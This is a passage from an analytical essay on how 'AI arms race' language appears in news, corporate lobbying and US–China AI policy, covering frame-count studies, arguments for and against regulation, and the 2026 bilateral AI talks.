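Comparing two newspapers can separate some of these explanations. Business focus and sources vary between articles, so a researcher can compare only the two newspapers' business articles, or only their articles that quote no one but company executives, and see how much of the contrast remains. To test for general negativity, she can add each newspaper's articles on other subjects and measure their tone with a question that isn't about AI.

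Country, owner and political setting, by contrast, are the same for every article a newspaper publishes at a given time, so collecting more texts from the same two newspapers wouldn't help separate their effects. A researcher would need more newspapers, such as a second one from Hong Kong with a different owner. Alternatively, she could compare the South China Morning Post's coverage before and after Alibaba bought it, and before and after the National Security Law took effect. Because AI also changed so much in those years, she would need to follow a newspaper that went through neither event as well.

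## What race language does in debates on AI governance

Nguyen and Hekman offer the arms-race study as a starting point for theory about media and international politics, and their abstract makes no policy recommendation. Other authors argue that talk of a race weakens the rules on AI and discourages cooperation with China. Their evidence comes mostly from politicians and companies, and much less from news.

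### How common the competition frame is

Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021), in *Contending Frames*, counted race language in American news for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They found 125,567 articles from 2012 to 2020 that mentioned AI, and used software to search them for the competition frame and three others: "killer robots" (weapons that choose their own targets), "world without work" (machines replacing workers) and "economic gold rush" (the wealth AI could create).

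| Frame | Occurrences, 2012–2020 | Occurrences in 2020 | Share of AI articles in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1,702 | 728 | 1.3% |
| World without work | 688 | 301 | 0.5% |
| Economic gold rush | 670 | 337 | 0.6% |
| Killer robots | 480 | 96 | 0.2% |

The competition frame was the most common of the four. In 2020 it occurred about as often as the other three combined, but still appeared in only about one in 77 AI articles. Across the whole collection, more than 95 per cent of articles used none of the four frames, and many of those were plain financial reports.

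The search rule missed a lot of race language. The software counted the competition frame only if a mention of AI appeared within 20 characters (about three or four words) of a term such as "arms race", "Sputnik", "rivalry" or "battle". This rule catches "AI arms race" but misses "an arms race to build the most powerful artificial intelligence". It also misses an article that introduces AI in its first paragraph and calls it "the technology" when it gets to the arms race. The competition frame came first even though its test was stricter than those for the other frames, where most of the listed terms only had to appear somewhere in an article that mentioned AI.

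The rule also let in articles that had nothing to do with China, such as a notice about an "AI competition" for schoolchildren could have been. PR Newswire, which distributes companies' press releases, supplied 380 of the 1,702 occurrences, more than any other source and over three times as many as the New York Times. With two similar services, PRWeb and Business Wire, it supplied about 30 per cent of the total. The frame's share of AI articles peaked in 2015, two years before China announced its plan to lead the world in AI, so the peak can't have been a reaction to that plan.

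Even the researchers' example of the arms race frame may mention the frame without using it. The example is a CBS News sentence about tensions "stoking the narrative" of an AI arms race.

These figures are out of date, since they end two years before ChatGPT's release. Mota's sample runs to 2024, and the US–China rivalry is one of its main themes. But a theme is broader than a phrase within 20 characters of "AI", so comparing the two studies can't show whether the frame has become more common.

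Imbrie and colleagues suggest that general news outlets could undermine work on shared standards and safety testing if they settle on a story of competition, but they didn't measure this effect. They also found that articles with the competition frame mentioned Donald Trump more often than any other person, so politicians may also influence the press.

### From a race to weaker rules

Critics of race language argue that it can influence policy. Suppose a senator proposes that AI companies spend three months testing each new model before release. If her colleagues see AI mainly as a rivalry with China, they will ask how the bill affects the American lead before they ask whether the models are dangerous. If they think the lead decides everything, they will see a three-month delay as defeat and the bill as a handicap that the United States would impose on itself. The senator could reply that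 both countries should require the tests, but people who think they are in an arms race would find that naive.

Companies and officials treat rivalry as the main context. In its 2025 comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one for looser copyright rules on training data, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Post readers could therefore encounter the arms-race frame in an advertisement, which a study of news texts would normally leave out.

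A year later the phrase had reached military procurement. *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point* (Singh, 2026) quotes a January 2026 memorandum in which officials take the race for granted, mentioning "the AI arms race" in a sentence about replacing parts of computer systems. The evidence from news is weaker, since on Georgetown's count most AI articles in 2020 didn't present AI as a contest.

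Delay looks like defeat only to someone who believes that a small lead in AI could become decisive. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call this belief the dominance doctrine in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. Its supporters expect AI systems to eventually take over AI research, which would speed up the leading country's progress so that even a small lead would keep growing. The leader could use its AI to design weapons that cheaply disable an opponent's defences, perhaps including its nuclear deterrent. On this view, a few months could decide who runs the world. Amadori and colleagues contrast it with a "replacement doctrine", in which AI automates a great deal of work but doesn't overturn the military balance. A senator who held that second view could still call AI development a "race" but think that three months of testing would just cost companies three months of sales.

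Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" is close to the dominance doctrine. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote it as a sign that Americans already believe a race is under way. But the statement is evidence of a president's views, and newspapers may report such statements without sharing those views.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri disputes the idea that a lead would last, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. This is good evidence that ordinary progress doesn't produce durable leads, but weaker evidence against the dominance doctrine, which concerns what happens after AI automates research. A believer in that doctrine might even say that a narrow gap makes every month more important.

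The best-documented part of the path is the argument that regulation is a handicap. Abiri calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the view that every month of extra speed adds more to national security than oversight could by reducing risk. Mark Zuckerberg made a version of this argument as early as 2018, when he told the US Senate that limits on technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2024 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models. According to the site, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the same firm later launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

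This shows that companies use the argument, but not how often it works. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, whose supporters warned of losing the race to China, but it did not become law. Politicians who accept the argument may also have other reasons to oppose regulation, such as a preference for small government.

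Abiri adds that good regulation need not slow companies down, because clear rules reduce uncertainty and attract investment. However, he acknowledges that much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules. An emissions standard may lead a carmaker to invent a better engine, but it is less obvious that a three-month wait would lead an AI company to innovate.

A stronger objection to the Regulation Sacrifice is that both countries can make it at once. If the United States drops its tests to gain three months and China does the same, neither gains on the other, and both have untested models. Rendall and colleagues fear that such a race to the bottom could end with people losing control of AI far more intelligent than they are, a danger that earlier arms races didn't involve.

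The evidence on cooperation consists mostly of individual episodes. When Senator Bernie Sanders called for international cooperation on AI regulation in 2026, at an event with two Chinese scientists, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was letting any other nation set the global standard. The American AI plan of 2025 opens by declaring that the country is in a race for "global dominance", and a participant at a conference in Shanghai said that this declaration made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails.

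Talk of an AI race may affect scientists too. Heeks and He, who reviewed 62 publications on the "AI cold war", cite research on the China Initiative, an American programme of investigations that critics accused of racial profiling. Some Chinese-American scientists became so anxious that they considered leaving the country or stopped applying for federal grants. But espionage cases, visa rules and trade disputes also discourage joint research, and a literature review can't separate their effects from the effect of the language used.

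None of this establishes what news coverage contributes. A researcher could test that by writing two versions of an article about the senator's bill, one with the arms-race frame and one without, and showing each to half of a group of congressional staff. If those who read the arms-race version were less willing to support the bill, that would be evidence for the mechanism the critics describe. The experiment would not show whether the effect lasts through a week of other news.

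### The case for writing about a race

A journalist who never mentioned a race would misreport part of what is happening. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, and companies in both countries compete to build better models. Both armed forces are adopting AI. Heeks and He quote a 2023 Pentagon strategy aimed at "decisive superiority on the battlefield", and describe a Chinese military shift towards "intelligentized warfare". For military AI, the phrase "arms race" is close to literal. Much AI software also has both civilian and military uses (a program that plans a supermarket's deliveries might also plan an army's), so reporters can't always separate commercial competition from military competition.

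What leaders say about an AI race is news in itself. If a president announces that whoever wins AI wins, reporters have to cover it, and their articles will count as race language in a dictionary-based analysis. But reporters can choose whether to state the claim as fact, as in the headline "US must win AI race", or to attribute it, as in "Trump says US must win AI race", and then ask what winning would mean and who would profit from the attempt.

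Rivalry can also justify caution. A government that fears a rival will steal its best AI model has a reason to make the company guard it properly, which also protects it from criminals. Abiri himself accepts national security as the goal and argues that it requires stronger regulation, because poorly controlled AI could help enemies spread disinformation or make biological weapons. The senator could similarly warn her colleagues that an untested model could help a hostile state break into American hospitals.

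Belief in an AI race also doesn't determine which policies a politician will support. The Biden administration concluded that it should keep advanced chips out of China, which meant more regulation of American chipmakers. According to Transformer, several of the people behind those controls had spent time at the Georgetown centre that counted the frames. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, also wanted to win the race, but he thought it better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to develop its own.

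### Whether China is running the same race

In the strongest version of the story, both countries are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most competent people. Critics argue that this version is largely Western. Transformer points out that China's AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI plan, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and focuses on bringing AI into existing industries. In its five-year plan of March 2026, the Chinese government says only that it will "explore development paths" for general AI. It hasn't tried to centralise the country's computing power, which a state project to build AGI would probably require. Rendall and colleagues agree that China doesn't yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

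Transformer has a stake in this debate because, as its article discloses, its main funder also supported some of the think tanks that helped shape Biden's policy towards China. That connection is a reason to expect a more favourable account of those think tanks, but the article is critical of the ideas they promoted.

There are reasonable replies. Public plans wouldn't reveal a secret programme. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, which owns the South China Morning Post, have all said that they want to build AGI. Their companies spend far less than their American rivals, but a company that can't buy the best chips may spend less on AGI even if it wants it just as much. A country can also compete hard for markets and military advantage without making AGI its goal. Beijing officially rejects talk of a new cold war, but Heeks and He quote Chinese military lawmakers and experts who call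 AI-enabled combat capabilities "a focal point in major power competition", and Huang Ping's phrase "knockout game" came from Shenzhen.

Critics of the race story also disagree about how strong China is. Some writers in Heeks and He's review say that Americans exaggerate Chinese capabilities, much as they once believed in a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. One of them counted 61 notable AI models from the United States and 15 from China. Abiri argues nearly the opposite, that China has almost caught up. If China is far behind, the United States has time to slow down, whereas if China is level, hurrying won't produce a lasting lead. Either argument might be persuasive alone, but a politician who believes in the race can answer each with the evidence for the other.

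### The talks of 2026

Race language did not stop the American and Chinese governments from discussing AI in 2026. Before Trump and Xi's September summit, Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two leaders had already discussed AI guardrails once that year and signed nothing. Officials then held a first AI dialogue, even though Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time, a contrast Roytburg (2026) drew in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*.

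After the September summit in Washington, both governments announced that they would continue the dialogue, with another round in November, and set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported this alongside Trump's statements that beating China mattered most. Bessent, who had warned against letting any other nation set the standard for AI safety, pressed for the channel.

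The governments still framed the agreement differently. The White House said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese statement uses "AI" throughout. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are otherwise almost identical.

On 19 November, in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before they met. The day after the meeting, Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as Lawder and Chiacu (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

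Race language doesn't rule out cooperation, but it may make it shallower, and the vagueness of the US–China agreements on AI is consistent with that. Two days before the Shenzhen summit, the two governments still hadn't said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported on 28 November that neither side had explained how the military pledge would work. But agreements between rivals often start out vague, and nobody knows what the two governments would have signed if their leaders had never spoken of a race.

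The cold-war comparison may even have helped. Some people likened the incident channel to the "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, which the two governments set up because they were enemies and feared an accidental war. A politician who thinks of AI as a new cold war can draw on that precedent and on the arms control treaties that followed. But a hotline is easier to agree on because neither country has to give up any of its lead. It would be much harder for both to agree to delay a powerful model until it had passed safety tests.
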